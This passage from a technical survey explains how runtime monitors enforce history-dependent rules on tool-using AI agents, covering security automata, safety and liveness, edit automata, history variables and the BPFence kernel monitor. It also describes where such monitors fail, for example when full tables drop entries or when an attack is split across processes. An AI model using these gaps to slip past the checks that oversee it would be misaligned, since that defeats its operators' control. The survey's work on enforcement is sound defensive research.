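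In *Execution Monitoring Enforcement under Memory-Limitation Constraints* (2008), Talhi, Tawbi and Debbabi study *bounded-history automata*, which store a history of at most a fixed length. How much a checker can do with so little space depends on what it stores. The argument against windows applies if new actions always push out old ones, but room for one action is enough for the office agent if the checker keeps the read and discards the searches.

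If each entry in an unordered record includes its step number, as in {(search, 2), (read, 1)}, sorting the entries recovers the full trace. Fong points out that a monitor that keeps a set of numbered actions can therefore enforce everything that a monitor with the full history can.

### Forbidden subsequences

The office rule can also be stated as a single forbidden pattern: "read" followed at any distance by "send". In *On Languages Piecewise Testable in the Strict Sense*, Rogers, Heinz and colleagues call a set of sequences *strictly piecewise* if a finite list of such forbidden patterns defines it. They came to the subject from linguistics. In Sarcee (also called Tsuut'ina), for example, a sound like "s" may not come anywhere before a sound like "sh" in a word, but it may come after one.

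A set of sequences is strictly piecewise exactly when deleting symbols from a permitted sequence always leaves a permitted sequence. Rules against leaks, conflicts between two banks and extra refunds meet this condition, because deleting steps from a run cannot create any of these. A rule that requires approval before a sale does not, because deleting "approve" from "approve, sell" leaves an unauthorised sale. A list of forbidden subsequences therefore cannot express a precondition.

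A monitor for one forbidden pattern of $k$ actions needs $k$ states. It stores how much of the pattern has occurred and denies the action that would complete it. The pattern "read, send" needs two states, or one bit, and "read, compress, send" needs three. A set of past actions is not enough for the three-step pattern, because the set is the same after "read, compress" as after "compress, read".

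Rogers and colleagues also show that once the smallest monitor for a strictly piecewise rule denies an action, it denies that action for the rest of the run. A rule that lets a ban expire, or lets a later approval lift it, is therefore not strictly piecewise.

A checker could record every subsequence of up to $k$ past actions instead of only the set of past actions. With $k = 1$ this is Fong's set, and with $k = 2$ the checker can tell "a, b" from "b, a". But no value of $k$ is enough to enforce the publishing rule. After the agent has gone through "edit, approve" $k$ times, every sequence of up to $k$ edits and approvals has occurred as a subsequence. Another edit then cancels the approval without changing the record.

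### Finding out which record a rule needs

A record is too weak for a rule if two permitted traces leave it identical but the next action is acceptable after only one of them, as happened with the mailbox. For a window, the usual way to find such a pair is to add harmless actions until the important one drops out of the window. For a set, the usual way is to reorder or repeat past actions. The test for forbidden subsequences is to delete actions from a permitted trace and check whether the result is still permitted.

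| Rule | A window is enough | A set is enough | Forbidden subsequences can express it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never send in the step right after reading | yes | no | no |
| Never send after reading | no | yes | yes |
| Never open the files of two competing banks | no | yes | yes |
| Sell only after an approval, however old | no | yes | no |
| Refund at most once | no | yes | yes |
| Refund at most twice | no | no | yes |
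| Publish only if approved since the last edit | no | no | no |

If the rule is available as a finite automaton, a program can check whether a window or an unordered record is enough to enforce it. For windows, Lambert describes a method by Edlefsen and colleagues that takes time proportional to the square of the automaton's size. It starts from the smallest automaton for the rule and follows pairs of different states as both receive the same actions. If some sequence of actions returns a pair to where it started without merging the two states, no window is long enough. In the office monitor, "search" leaves the states "has read" and "has not read" unchanged, so repeating it never merges them. In the monitor for "never send in the step right after reading", any action that both states permit merges them immediately, so a window of one action is enough.

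A similar search can test whether the set of past actions is enough to enforce a rule. The program explores the automaton while recording which actions have occurred. If it reaches two different states with the same set, the set is not enough. For the publishing rule, this happens after two steps, because "edit, approve" and "approve, edit" lead to different states. That automaton has only two states, so one bit recording whether the current version is approved would enforce the rule exactly.

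## Safety and liveness, and what a rule that can only stop the agent can enforce

A checker that stores the whole trace never confuses two histories, but it still cannot enforce Elkoussy and Perez's rule that every search must eventually lead to a citation, because that rule requires an action, while the office rule forbids one. Lamport's *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs* (1977) separated these two kinds of requirement because they need different methods of proof. A safety property is a requirement that "something will not happen", and a liveness property is a requirement that "something must happen". For one of his programs, which passes messages through a buffer with limited room, "the sender never puts a message into a full buffer" is a safety property, and "the program eventually finishes" is a liveness property.

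### The definitions

A requirement that something eventually happens puts no limit on how long the agent may take, so traces may now be infinite as well as finite. Let $\Sigma^\infty$ be the set of all finite and infinite traces. *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) gave the first formal definition of liveness, along with a formal definition of safety. Both definitions used only infinite sequences, but the versions below also cover finite traces because an agent may stop at any step. A trace counts as an extension of itself.

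- $P$ is a *safety property* if every trace outside $P$ has a finite prefix with no extension in $P$.
- $P$ is a *liveness property* if every finite trace has an extension in $P$.

A finite trace with no extension in $P$ is a *bad prefix*. Every violation of a safety property therefore begins with a bad prefix, while a liveness property has no bad prefixes. For the office agent, "read, search, send" is a bad prefix. The citation rule has none, since adding "cite" repairs any finite trace. Only the property that permits every trace is both safety and liveness, because a safety property with no bad prefixes has no violations.

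Whether a requirement is a safety property can depend on whether finite traces count. Suppose an agent must log in first and then run forever. If only infinite traces count, this is a safety property, because no later action can undo a wrong first one. As Basin and colleagues point out for a requirement of this form, it stops being a safety property when finite traces also count, because the empty trace violates it but can still be extended into one that satisfies it.

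If finite traces are included, cutting a permitted trace short never violates a safety property. If the shortened trace were a violation, it would contain a bad prefix, and the original would contain it too.

### Splitting a requirement into its two parts

Alpern and Schneider proved that every sequence property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. Given $P$, let $S$ be the set of traces whose finite prefixes all have an extension in $P$, and let

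$$L = P \cup (\Sigma^\infty \setminus S).$$

- $S$ is a safety property. A trace outside $S$ has a finite prefix with no extension in $P$, and everything that starts with that prefix is outside $S$ too.
- $L$ is a liveness property. If a finite trace has an extension in $P$, that extension is in $L$. If it has none, the trace is outside $S$ and so already in $L$.
- $S \cap L = P$, because $P$ lies inside $S$ and the rest of $L$ lies outside it.

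$S$ is also the smallest safety property that contains $P$. The original proof uses a topology in which safety properties are the closed sets and liveness properties are the dense sets.

Suppose an agent looks after a server and can back up files, delete them, and grant or revoke one contractor's temporary access. The requirement is "no deletion before a backup, and every temporary access grant is eventually revoked". To find $S$, we ask which finite traces can still be extended to a permitted trace. If the agent deleted something before its first backup, no later action can make the trace permitted. Otherwise, adding "revoke" gives a permitted trace. $S$ is therefore "no deletion before a backup". $L$ is "either the agent eventually revokes every grant, or it deleted something before its first backup".

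| Trace | In $S$ | In $L$ | In $P$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| backup, delete | yes | yes | yes |
| grant, backup | yes | no | no, but "revoke" would repair it |
| delete | no | yes | no |
| delete, grant | no | yes | no |

The last trace is in $L$ only because of the early deletion. The simpler requirement "the agent eventually revokes every grant" excludes that trace, but it is also a liveness property and gives $P$ when combined with $S$. So the split is not unique, and the formula gives the weakest liveness part that works.

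Here the two parts matched the two halves of the English sentence, but they don't always. Suppose the agent must eventually revoke every grant and must never revoke anything after logging out. The ban on late revocations is a safety property, but it is only part of $S$. "Grant, log out" is also a bad prefix, because the agent can no longer revoke the grant without breaking the ban. $S$ therefore also forbids logging out while a grant is open, and granting access after logging out.

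A designer therefore has to combine the requirements before looking for bad prefixes. Schneider notes that several checkers running together enforce the conjunction of what each enforces alone. If each half of the sentence had its own checker, the revocation checker could not block anything and the log-out checker would have no late revocation to block, so "grant, log out" would get through. None of these papers discusses such a case, but the need to combine the requirements follows from the definition of $S$.

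A program can do this if a suitable finite automaton describes the whole requirement. *Recognizing Safety and Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1986) gives a method in which the program deletes every state from which the automaton can no longer reach an accepting state, then makes all the remaining states accepting. The resulting automaton describes $S$. In the log-out example, the program would delete the state "logged out with a grant open".

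Whether each part of a requirement is a liveness property is a poor guide to what a checker can enforce. Alpern and Schneider also show that any property is the intersection of two liveness properties, provided there are at least two actions. For example, the office rule "never send after reading" is the intersection of "keep the rule or end in endless searching" and "keep the rule or end in endless reading". Both are liveness properties, but no run can end in both ways, so a run that satisfies both must keep the rule.

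### Why halting can enforce only safety properties

Schneider considers a mechanism that watches a program's steps and ends the program if the next step would break the rule. The mechanism has no information about what the program will do later or what it might have done instead. He derives three conditions on what such a mechanism can enforce.

1. *It judges each run by itself.* The mechanism sees only one run, so the requirement must be a sequence property, unlike a limit on what outsiders can infer.
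2. *If it rejects a finite trace, it rejects every extension of that trace.* After "search", a mechanism might wait, because "search, cite" is fine. But the agent may stop there, and the mechanism would then have let a violation through. It has to reject "search", after which no extension can occur.
3. *It rejects every violation after finitely many steps.* An agent that searches for ever and never cites breaks the citation rule, but no single step completes the violation. A mechanism can act only at some particular step.

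Any trace that breaks the rule has a finite prefix that the mechanism rejects, and the mechanism then rejects every trace that starts with that prefix. The prefix is therefore a bad prefix, and the property is a safety property.

A checker with the full history can detect that a grant has not been revoked, but it cannot make the server agent revoke it. If the checker approves the grant and the agent stops before revoking it, the contractor keeps the access. Refusing the grant would also block "grant, revoke", which is permitted. Since $S$ is the smallest safety property containing $P$, the strongest rule this checker can enforce without stopping a permitted run is "no deletion before a backup".

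A checker that can only stop the agent can still prevent a harm of omission if a later action depends on the omitted one. If the agent skips a backup, it causes harm only when it deletes something, and the checker can refuse the deletion. A designer can sometimes create such a dependence. For example, if the checker refuses any new grant while an earlier one is open, the agent can leave at most one open when it stops. Schneider's rule for the online seller works the same way.

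Recent papers apply these results to AI agents. *Local Allow, Global Deny* (2026) classes the guardrails around such agents as execution monitors and so applies Schneider's limits to them, and *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) lists his theorem among the classical results on enforcement. Many guardrails refuse an action and let the agent continue. Schneider argues that a mechanism that can either refuse an action or halt the run can enforce no more than one that can only halt it. A mechanism that could never halt the program could enforce less, because some safety properties permit no next step after certain traces. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) reaches a compatible conclusion about existing systems, that blocking unsafe actions does not by itself ensure that an agent completes its task safely.

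### Replacing "eventually" with a deadline

Schneider's example of a liveness requirement is that nobody should wait forever to use a shared resource. Any finite wait could still end in access to the resource, so there is no bad prefix. An older definition by Gligor instead sets a maximum waiting time. A longer wait is a bad prefix, so the requirement becomes a safety property.

We can do the same for the server agent by requiring it to revoke each grant within its next three actions. "Grant, search, search, search" is then a bad prefix, so after "grant, search, search", the checker blocks every action except "revoke". *ProbGuard* (2025), a system that estimates an AI agent's chance of staying safe, similarly converts requirements to respond within a set limit into the condition that a violation never occurs.

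The deadline is stricter than a requirement to revoke eventually. An agent that revokes its first grant after one step, its second after two, and so on always revokes eventually but will miss any fixed deadline. However, an agent that stops after "grant, search, search" has kept the rule, since it never took a third action without revoking, and the contractor still has access. A deadline in minutes would rule this out, but a checker that can only stop the agent could not enforce it because, as Schneider points out, time keeps passing after a program is halted. A limit in seconds is therefore a safety property that such a checker cannot enforce, although it can enforce the same limit in execution steps.

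### When stopping does the damage

Suppose an agent moves \$500 by debiting one account and then crediting another. One rule allows it to credit only the account the customer named, and another requires every debit to be followed by its matching credit. The agent makes the debit and then proposes to credit the wrong account. A checker that halts the agent at this point enforces the first rule but leaves the second broken, because the \$500 has left one account without reaching another.

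Schneider's result is consistent with this, because stopping early never breaks a safety property. "Every debit must be followed by its credit" is not a safety property, since it permits "debit, credit" but not "debit" alone. People usually want an agent to satisfy both kinds of requirement, and halting the agent can violate those that are not safety properties.

One remedy is to change what counts as an action. If the bank offers a single "transfer" that makes both entries or neither, there is no moment at which only the debit has happened. The checker can then inspect the amount and both accounts before any money moves.

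### Monitors that hold back or insert actions

A monitor can get a similar effect from separate actions if it can do more than approve actions or halt the agent. Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2003), in *Edit Automata*, describe monitors that can also suppress an agent's actions or insert their own.

| Agent proposes | Monitor holds back | Monitor carries out |
|---|---|---|
| debit | debit | nothing |
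| credit | nothing | debit, credit |
| debit, then stops | debit | nothing |

The monitor reports to the agent that the debit has gone through, although it hasn't yet. If the credit never comes, the debit doesn't go through. Databases use the same technique for transactions.

In *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (2005), Ligatti and colleagues identify which properties edit automata can enforce. They define an *infinite renewal property* as one where an infinite trace is permitted exactly when infinitely many of its finite prefixes are. An edit automaton can enforce any such property if the empty trace is permitted and a program can decide whether any given finite trace is permitted. It holds actions back until the trace so far is permitted, then releases them. Edit automata cannot exactly enforce any other property, except in a special case where only one continuation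 is possible and the monitor can compute it.

Every safety property is an infinite renewal property, and so are some liveness properties, such as the requirement that a program that does anything at all must eventually perform an audit. If every run ends, the condition on infinite traces has no effect, so the monitor can enforce any checkable property that permits the empty trace.

The server agent's grants show where the limit lies. With one contractor, the requirement is a renewal property, because each revocation completes a permitted prefix, provided that no deletion came before a backup. With two contractors, the agent could produce this endless trace:

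grant A, grant B, revoke A, grant A, revoke B, grant B, revoke A, …

The agent eventually revokes each grant, but at least one is always open after the first action. A monitor that waited until no grants were open would hold back the entire run. Ligatti and colleagues give the same sequence for a program that opens and closes two resources.

Holding actions back also works only if the agent can continue without their real effects. Ligatti and colleagues explain that a monitor cannot pretend to send an email, let the agent read the reply, and then decide whether to send the email. Delay is also a problem when an action's effect depends on when it happens. Even with one contractor, holding back "grant" until the agent proposes "revoke" would satisfy the requirement, but the contractor would have no time to use the access.

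The monitor could instead allow the grant and insert the revocation itself when the agent stops. But in Ligatti and colleagues' model, the monitor acts only in response to an action that the agent proposes, so it can't insert the revocation once the agent stops proposing actions. A practical system could treat the end of a run as an action and revoke any open grant then. The monitor would need permission to revoke the grant, and Ligatti and colleagues note that a monitor may lack the secret keys that some actions require.

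### Actions that a monitor cannot block

Schneider's halting mechanism can prevent any step the program takes, and edit automata can suppress any action. *Runtime Enforcement With Partial Control* (Khoury and Hallé, 2018) instead sorts actions by what the monitor can do about them.

| Monitor can block it | Monitor can insert it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | opening a file |
| yes | no | sending an email |
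| no | yes | a delay before the system handles a request |
| no | no | a tick of the clock |

They place every action in Schneider's model in the second row and every action in Ligatti and colleagues' model in the first. Basin and colleagues use the second row, whose actions they call *controllable*, and the fourth, whose actions they call *only observable*.

Basin and colleagues' rule against logging in soon after a failure is enforceable because the checker can block the login. They contrast it with a rule that a system must deliver whatever is requested within three ticks of the request. The sequence "request, tick, tick, tick" is permitted, since the delivery may still come before the next tick. A fourth tick before the delivery breaks the rule, and the checker could not have prevented that tick, even by stopping the system earlier.

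Both rules are safety properties in the ordinary sense, so a condition for enforceability has to be stricter. Let $U$ be the set of traces that can occur and $O$ the set of actions that the checker can only observe. Basin and colleagues require that

> every trace in $U$ that violates $P$ has a finite prefix that does not end in an action from $O$ and has no extension in $P \cap U$.

In other words, the checker must have been able to block an action that made the violation certain. A forbidden login meets this condition, but a fourth tick does not. If $O$ is empty and every trace can occur, the condition is the ordinary definition of safety.

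Schneider showed only that an enforceable requirement must be a safety property. Basin and colleagues give conditions that are both necessary and sufficient, assuming that a program can decide which finite traces can occur. A checker can then enforce $P$ exactly when $P$ meets the stricter condition, $P$ permits the empty trace, and a program can decide whether a finite trace is the start of some permitted trace that can occur.

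Whether a checker can enforce a requirement can depend on which actions it can block. In another of their examples, a system must respond to a failure by undoing its earlier steps in reverse order before it does anything else. Suppose an agent creates A and then B, fails, undoes B, and fails again before undoing A. The second failure breaks the rule. A checker could enforce the rule if it could block failures, but not if it could only observe them.

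If a deterministic finite automaton describes the requirement, these cases are easy to find. The designer looks for a state that a permitted run can reach and where an action the checker can observe but not stop would cause a violation. For automata that allow several transitions on the same action, Basin and colleagues prove that the problem is PSPACE-complete, so all known methods take exponential time in the worst case. For automata with an unlimited stack, no program can decide every case.

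A three-minute deadline for revoking the contractor's access fails this test. A monitor that can insert "revoke" can keep a timer and end the access itself before the deadline. A checker that can only block actions can guarantee the deadline is met only by refusing to grant access in the first place.

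## History variables and product automata

If a monitor stores the right state, a rule about the whole sequence becomes a test on one action and one stored state.

### Security automata

Schneider calls a monitor of this kind a *security automaton*. It consists of

- a set $Q$ of states, which may be infinite,
- a set $Q_0$ of initial states,
- a set of input symbols, which here are the actions in $\Sigma$,
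- a transition function $\delta$, which gives the possible next states for each state and action.

The automaton may be in several states at once. Its current set $Q'$ starts as $Q_0$, and each action $a$ changes it to

$$\bigcup_{q \in Q'} \delta(q, a).$$

If the set becomes empty, no transition exists and the automaton rejects the trace. The automaton for "never send after reading" has two states and is only ever in one of them:

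```
            send, search               read, search
              +----+                     +----+
              |    v                     |    v
 start ---> [ not read ] --- read ---> [ has read ]
```

The automaton has no transition for "send" from the state "has read", so it rejects "read, search, send" at the last action. No later action can make a rejected trace acceptable. The automaton accepts every trace, finite or infinite, in which each action has a transition from the current state. Security automata therefore describe only safety properties.

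To enforce the rule, a checker runs the automaton alongside the program and ends the program if its next step has no transition.

A state can be a data structure. In one of Schneider's examples, it is a table of which users hold which rights over which files. A user with control over a file can give someone else access to it, and the checker then tests the next request against the updated table. There are too many possible tables to draw each one as a state in a diagram, but the rules for updating the table fit on half a page.

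Schneider also points out that the checker can skip any action that would leave the state unchanged. The office checker needs to examine only reads until the first read, and only sends after that. The filter that picks out these actions needs protection too, because a program that could alter it could escape the rule. His SASI prototypes, for Intel machine code and Java bytecode, insert the automaton into the program. They add a variable for the state, which only the inserted code can access, and instructions that update it.

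### Recording the past without changing the program

Adding variables to a program to record what it has done is an older idea from proofs about parallel programs. Owicki and Gries (1976), in *Verifying Properties of Parallel Programs*, added "auxiliary variables" to a program to help prove it correct. As Hannemann and Bredereke (2004) explain in *The Proof Method of Owicki & Gries*, these variables may appear only in assignments to auxiliary variables, never in a condition. The program's own variables therefore take the same values with or without them. A *history variable* is an auxiliary variable that records past steps.

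In *The Existence of Refinement Mappings*, Abadi and Lamport (1988) state what it means for a history variable to leave a system unchanged. Let $s$ be a state of the original system and $(s, h)$ the same state with the variable added.

- The possible starting values of $s$ are the same as before.
- Every step from $(s, h)$ to $(s', h')$ is a step the original system could take from $s$ to $s'$, or it leaves $s$ as it was.
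- If the original system can go from $s$ to $s'$, the new one can go from $(s, h)$ to $(s', h')$ for some $h'$, whatever $h$ is.

Because of the last condition, the variable can never block a step. A security automaton does block steps, so its state is not yet a history variable. It becomes one if we add a "violated" state, which the automaton enters whenever it would have had no transition and then never leaves. The automaton can now follow the agent through any trace without blocking anything. The checker decides separately whether to block, and refuses any action that would change the variable to "violated". This uses the variable in a condition, which Owicki and Gries's method forbids. The checker does so because its purpose is to change what the program does.

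A history variable can hold more or less detail. *Prophecy Made Simple* (Lamport and Merz, 2020) describes a program that receives integers and outputs the average so far after each one. One version stores the sum and the count, and another stores the entire list. Given 3 and then −2, both output 3 and then ½. The list determines the sum and the count, but different lists can have the same sum and count. Lamport and Merz prove that the first version implements the second by adding a history variable to the first that stores the list.

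Abadi and Lamport prove that a state machine can generate any safety property if its state includes the whole trace so far, but this record grows with every step.

Lamport advises against using history variables where possible. In his notes on *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*, he argues that a program's next step depends on its current state, not on its history, so a proof that uses a history variable "doesn't capture the real reason why a program works". He makes an exception for requirements that are about history, such as the office rule.

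### Prophecy variables

Sometimes the correct treatment of a step depends on what happens later. Abadi and Lamport compare two systems that each display ten arbitrary values. One picks all ten before displaying any, and the other picks each value as it is displayed. An observer can't tell them apart. But to match them state by state, the second system would need to contain values it has not yet picked, which no record of the past can supply. A *prophecy variable* supplies them by predicting future steps.

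Lamport and Merz use a simpler kind of prophecy variable. In one example, a program receives a number and then either processes or discards it. The added variable predicts which will happen next. It takes the value "do" or "undo" when the program starts and again after each number is dealt with, and the program may take only the step that matches the prediction. Every run of the original program has a matching run of the new one in which all the predictions are correct, so the visible behaviour is the same.

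Adding a prophecy variable can eliminate runs that the original machine allows. Suppose a machine counts upwards from 0 and may stop at any number up to 9, and the variable predicts how many steps remain. Adding this variable eliminates none of the machine's runs. But if the machine has no upper limit, it eliminates the run that counts for ever, because no finite prediction is correct for that run. Abadi and Lamport therefore require that each state have only finitely many possible predictions.

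A prophecy variable would turn even Elkoussy and Perez's citation rule into a test on single steps. Let $p$ be "yes" whenever a citation will occur later in the run, and "no" otherwise. A trace keeps the rule exactly when $p$ is "yes" at every search. This is legitimate in a proof, which considers complete runs, because $p$ has a correct value at every step of a complete run. Lamport and Merz stress that a specification with a prophecy variable is a condition that a run meets or fails, not a method for producing runs. A checker that has to approve a search when it is requested has only the run so far, which is enough to compute a history variable but not to determine $p$. This agrees with Schneider's result that halting cannot enforce the citation rule.

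### Building the product

A *product automaton* combines a model of the task with the automaton for a rule. Suppose the office file can be closed or open. Reading opens a closed file, closing it is possible only while it is open, and the agent can send messages at any time. The task model has two states:

| File | read | close | send |
|---|---|---|---|
| closed | open | impossible | closed |
| open | impossible | closed | open |

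The rule automaton has the states "not read", "has read" and "violated", and closing the file does not change its state. A state of the product is a pair $(s, q)$, with $s$ from the task model and $q$ from the rule automaton. If $T$ is the task model's transition function, each action updates both parts:

$$(s, q) \xrightarrow{\;a\;} (T(s,a),\ \delta(q,a)).$$

We start from (closed, not read) and follow every possible action.

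1. From (closed, not read), sending changes nothing, and reading leads to (open, has read).
2. From (open, has read), closing leads to (closed, has read), and sending leads to (open, violated).
3. From (closed, has read), reading leads back to (open, has read), and sending leads to (closed, violated).
4. From either violated state, every action leads to a violated state.

The agent can reach five of the $2 \times 3 = 6$ pairs. It can't reach (open, not read), because the only way to open the file is to read it.

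The product splits the task state "closed" into versions that differ only in what happened earlier. The agent may send in (closed, not read) but not in (closed, has read). The rule "never send after reading" becomes "never enter a state whose second part is *violated*". This condition applies to single states, so one can check it without knowing how the agent got there.

The equivalence holds for any rule automaton with a "violated" state. The second part of the pair changes exactly as it would if the automaton ran alone, so after a trace $\tau$ it is "violated" if and only if $\tau$ breaks the rule. The approval rule is then short:

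$$A(\tau, a) = \text{permit} \iff \delta(q, a) \neq \text{violated},$$

where $q$ is the stored state after $\tau$. The verdict depends on $\tau$ only through $q$.

### The least memory that is enough

A checker can give two histories the same stored state only if it never has to treat them differently later. For a sequence property $P$, define

$$\tau \sim \tau' \iff \text{for every finite sequence } \sigma,\ (\tau\sigma \in P \iff \tau'\sigma \in P).$$

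Traces related in this way form a class, and all traces in a class permit the same continuations. John Myhill and Anil Nerode showed in the late 1950s that a finite automaton for $P$ exists only if there are finitely many classes, in which case the smallest deterministic one has one state per class.

Two traces need different states if some continuation is permitted after only one of them. For the office agent, "send" separates traces with a read from traces without one, and no continuation separates two permitted traces that both contain a read, so there are two classes of permitted traces. The table gives the counts for this rule and two others. In each case, all forbidden traces form one more class, which a checker that blocks violations never needs to store.

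| Rule | What the state records | Classes of permitted traces | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never send after reading | whether a read has occurred | 2 | 1 |
| Refund at most twice | 0, 1 or 2 refunds | 3 | 2 |
| Disclose at most two of birth date, postcode and sex | which items are out | 1 + 3 + 3 = 7 | 3 |

The last row has one class with nothing disclosed, three with one item disclosed and three with two. Tracking only the number of disclosed items would take just three states, but it would not be enough, because it also matters which items they are. If one agent has disclosed the birth date and another the postcode, and both go on to disclose the postcode and then the sex, the first has released all three items and the second only two.

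A limit of 1,000 refunds has 1,001 classes of permitted traces, so tracking it takes only ten bits. But the rule "never issue more refunds than there have been orders" has infinitely many classes. The surplus of orders over refunds can grow without limit, and each surplus needs its own state because it permits a different number of further refunds. Schneider's example is a rule that some variable must always equal the sum of its earlier values, which also needs an ever larger store. He doubts that this matters in practice, because the rules that real systems enforce use modest amounts of storage.

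Lamport and Merz's two versions of the averaging program show that a program can need to remember much less than its full history. If two lists of inputs have the same sum and count, they give the same averages whatever inputs follow. If they differ in either number, some next input gives different averages. The program therefore needs to keep only the sum and the count, however long the list.

### Medvedev's theorem

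No window of recent actions is long enough to check the office rule, but a short window is enough if each action in the trace is labelled with the automaton's state. A classical theorem extends this to every *regular* set of traces, meaning every set that a finite automaton can recognise. Each such set can be obtained by taking a set of labelled traces that can be checked with a window of two labelled actions, then erasing the labels. Crespi Reghizzi and San Pietro (2011) note in *From Regular to Strictly Locally Testable Languages* that the theorem is often credited to Yuri Medvedev.

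Their version of the proof replaces each action $a$ by a pair $\langle q, a\rangle$, where $q$ is the state just before the action. With $n$ states and $|\Sigma|$ actions, this gives $n \cdot |\Sigma|$ labelled actions. The window checks that

- the label on the first action is the initial state,
- for neighbours $\langle q, a\rangle\langle q', b\rangle$, the action $a$ takes the automaton from $q$ to $q'$,
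- the last action leads to an accepting state.

The office automaton has two states, 0 for "not read" and 1 for "has read", so there are six labelled actions. The correct labels for "read, search, send" are $\langle 0, \text{read}\rangle \langle 1, \text{search}\rangle \langle 1, \text{send}\rangle$. The check fails because state 1 has no transition for "send". Labelling the last action $\langle 0, \text{send}\rangle$ does not hide the leak, because the window then contains $\langle 1, \text{search}\rangle\langle 0, \text{send}\rangle$, and a search does not take state 1 to state 0.

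The checker needs the window of two only to catch false labels. If it can trust the labels, a memoryless rule that refuses $\langle 1, \text{send}\rangle$ is enough. A log that records "send after reading" as a separate action is a simple example of such labelling.

A designer can also use fewer labels by checking a longer window. For an automaton with 1,000 states, the construction above needs 1,000 versions of each action. Crespi Reghizzi and San Pietro prove that two versions, or one extra bit per action, are always enough if the window grows in proportion to the logarithm of the number of states. They spread the code for a state over several successive actions. For 1,000 states, a window of under 40 actions is enough. In general, two versions are also the minimum. For example, if the permitted traces are those that repeat a single action an even number of times, no window is long enough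 to check them with only one version of that action.

### Many rules at once

To check several rules at once, Schneider combines their automata into one that rejects a trace whenever any of them would. Each state of the combined automaton is a tuple with one entry per rule, so adding a rule can multiply the number of states. Ten independent rules with two states each have $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ combinations, and the product with a task model of 10,000 states may have over ten million states. This growth is called *state explosion*.

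It is mainly a problem when examining every possible run before the agent starts. A monitor follows only the run that happens, and for these ten rules it stores ten bits.

Galletta's *Enforcement of In-Kernel Stateful Security Policies via eBPF* (2026) relies on this difference. His system, BPFence, enforces rules that depend on earlier actions. It runs inside the kernel, the core of Linux, which programs must go through to open files, make connections or start other programs. BPFence turns each clause of a rule into a small automaton and runs these automata side by side. The number of combined states doubles with each clause, but the monitor's size grows only in proportion to the rule's length.

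### Rules written in temporal logic

People seldom write automata by hand. They more often write a formula in *temporal logic*, which adds words such as "once", "since", "always" and "eventually" to ordinary logic. A program then translates the formula into a monitor. How much the monitor must store depends heavily on whether the formula refers to the past or the future.

Past-time formulas are easy to monitor because each operator can be updated from its previous value. Let $r_t$ mean "the agent has read the file by step $t$" and $v_t$ mean "the current version has approval at step $t$". Then

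$$r_t = (a_t = \text{read}) \lor r_{t-1}, \qquad v_t = (a_t = \text{approve}) \lor (v_{t-1} \land a_t \neq \text{edit}).$$

Each operator takes one bit, so a formula with $m$ of them needs at most $m$ bits.

Future-time formulas can be much shorter than the memory they require. Suppose an agent types binary codes of $n$ digits, one digit at a time, and marks the last code as final. The final code must differ from all earlier ones. A future-time formula can express this rule by requiring that, for every earlier code, there is some position $i$ where the digit $i$ steps after its start differs from the digit $i$ steps after the start of the final code. The formula's length grows roughly with $n^2$. But when the final code begins, the monitor must have recorded which of the $2^n$ possible codes have already appeared. This takes $2^n$ bits, which allow $2^{2^n}$ different states. For ten digits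 that is 1,024 bits, and for forty it is more than a trillion. The rule requires this much memory whatever logic expresses it. Since $m$ past-time operators need at most $m$ bits, a past-time formula for the same rule would need at least $2^n$ operators.

Galletta avoids such cases by offering only a few constructs. A rule can forbid an action, forbid it once something else has happened, or require a response within a time limit. His example is an attack in which an intruder reads a private login key, uses it to connect to another machine, and then runs a command. The rule needs one bit to record that the process has read a key and another to record that it has since connected to the remote-login port. If the process tries to run a command when both bits are set, the kernel kills the process.

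In this language, the past includes the current action. This does not affect the login key, but the clause "forbid a refund once a refund has happened" would block even the first refund. To allow the first refund, the check would have to use the bit's value from before the current action, $r_{t-1}$ in the notation above. BPFence has a separate construct for counting repeated actions.

### Payees and other unbounded data

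Consider the rule "pay only payees a manager has approved". With ten possible payees, there are $2^{10}$ classes of permitted traces, one for each set of approved payees, so ten bits are enough to record the class of a trace. If new payees can appear at any time, the number of classes is infinite.

The usual remedy is to create a small automaton for each payee when the name first appears. BPFence uses variables for this. For example, a rule that requires a process to close every file within five seconds stores the file's identifying number when the process opens it. The process meets the deadline only if it closes a file with the same number in time.

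Kernel programs of this type can't allocate more memory while running, so BPFence keeps these entries in fixed-size tables. When a table is full, BPFence drops the entry that has gone unused the longest. Galletta notes that the monitor matches the rule only as long as all active entries fit. In the published pseudocode, each clause has one entry per process, so opening a second file before closing the first would overwrite the first file's deadline.

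The effect of losing an entry depends on the rule. If the checker loses the record that a manager approved a payee, it refuses a payment it should have allowed, but it remains sound. If the rule is "never pay the same payee twice" and the checker loses the record of an earlier payment, it allows a second one. If memory is limited, a designer can keep the checker sound for the second rule by having it refuse payments to new payees once the table is full.

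### Measured overhead

Galletta timed BPFence on a laptop with a test program that opened and closed a file 100,000 times. Without a monitor, each open-and-close took 1,318 nanoseconds (billionths of a second).

| Monitor | Added time | Overhead |
|---|---|---|
| 1 clause | 240 ns | 18.2% |
| 20 clauses | 295 ns | 22.4% |
| 1 bit of history | 260 ns | 19.7% |
| 10 bits of history | 432 ns | 32.8% |
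| 1 clause, no file path to look up | 71 ns | 5.4% |

An extra clause adds about 3 nanoseconds and an extra bit of history adds about 19, because each bit requires a table lookup. Working out the file's path, which is unrelated to memory, takes about 70% of the 240 nanoseconds.

These percentages are high because opening and closing a file is very fast. In a more realistic test, a web server handled 155,798 requests per second without a monitor and 147,223 with one, a loss of 5.5%. The monitor combined the login-key rule with one that restricts what a server process may do after it has started a command shell. The test included no attacks, so it measured the slowdown for ordinary traffic only. A delay of a few hundred nanoseconds would be too short to notice in an agent that waits for a language model at every step.

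Galletta also tried seven rules against imitations of known attacks, with one attacking program and one harmless program for each rule. BPFence blocked or reported every attack and left every harmless program alone. The result shows that the rules work as written, but so few programs provide little evidence of how often the rules would misfire in daily use.

Storing the bit therefore takes few resources, but the designer also has to decide which processes it covers. BPFence can keep a separate history for each process. Linux reuses process numbers, so BPFence clears a process's history when it exits to keep a new process with the same number from inheriting it. An attacker could also read the key in one process and have that process start a second one to make the connection, so BPFence copies a process's history to any process it starts. Copying does not help if two processes that are already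 running divide the attack between them, because neither history contains all of it. A single history for a group of processes would catch this, but one program's read would then restrict all the others in the group.

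## Tests of history-dependent rules on AI agents that use tools

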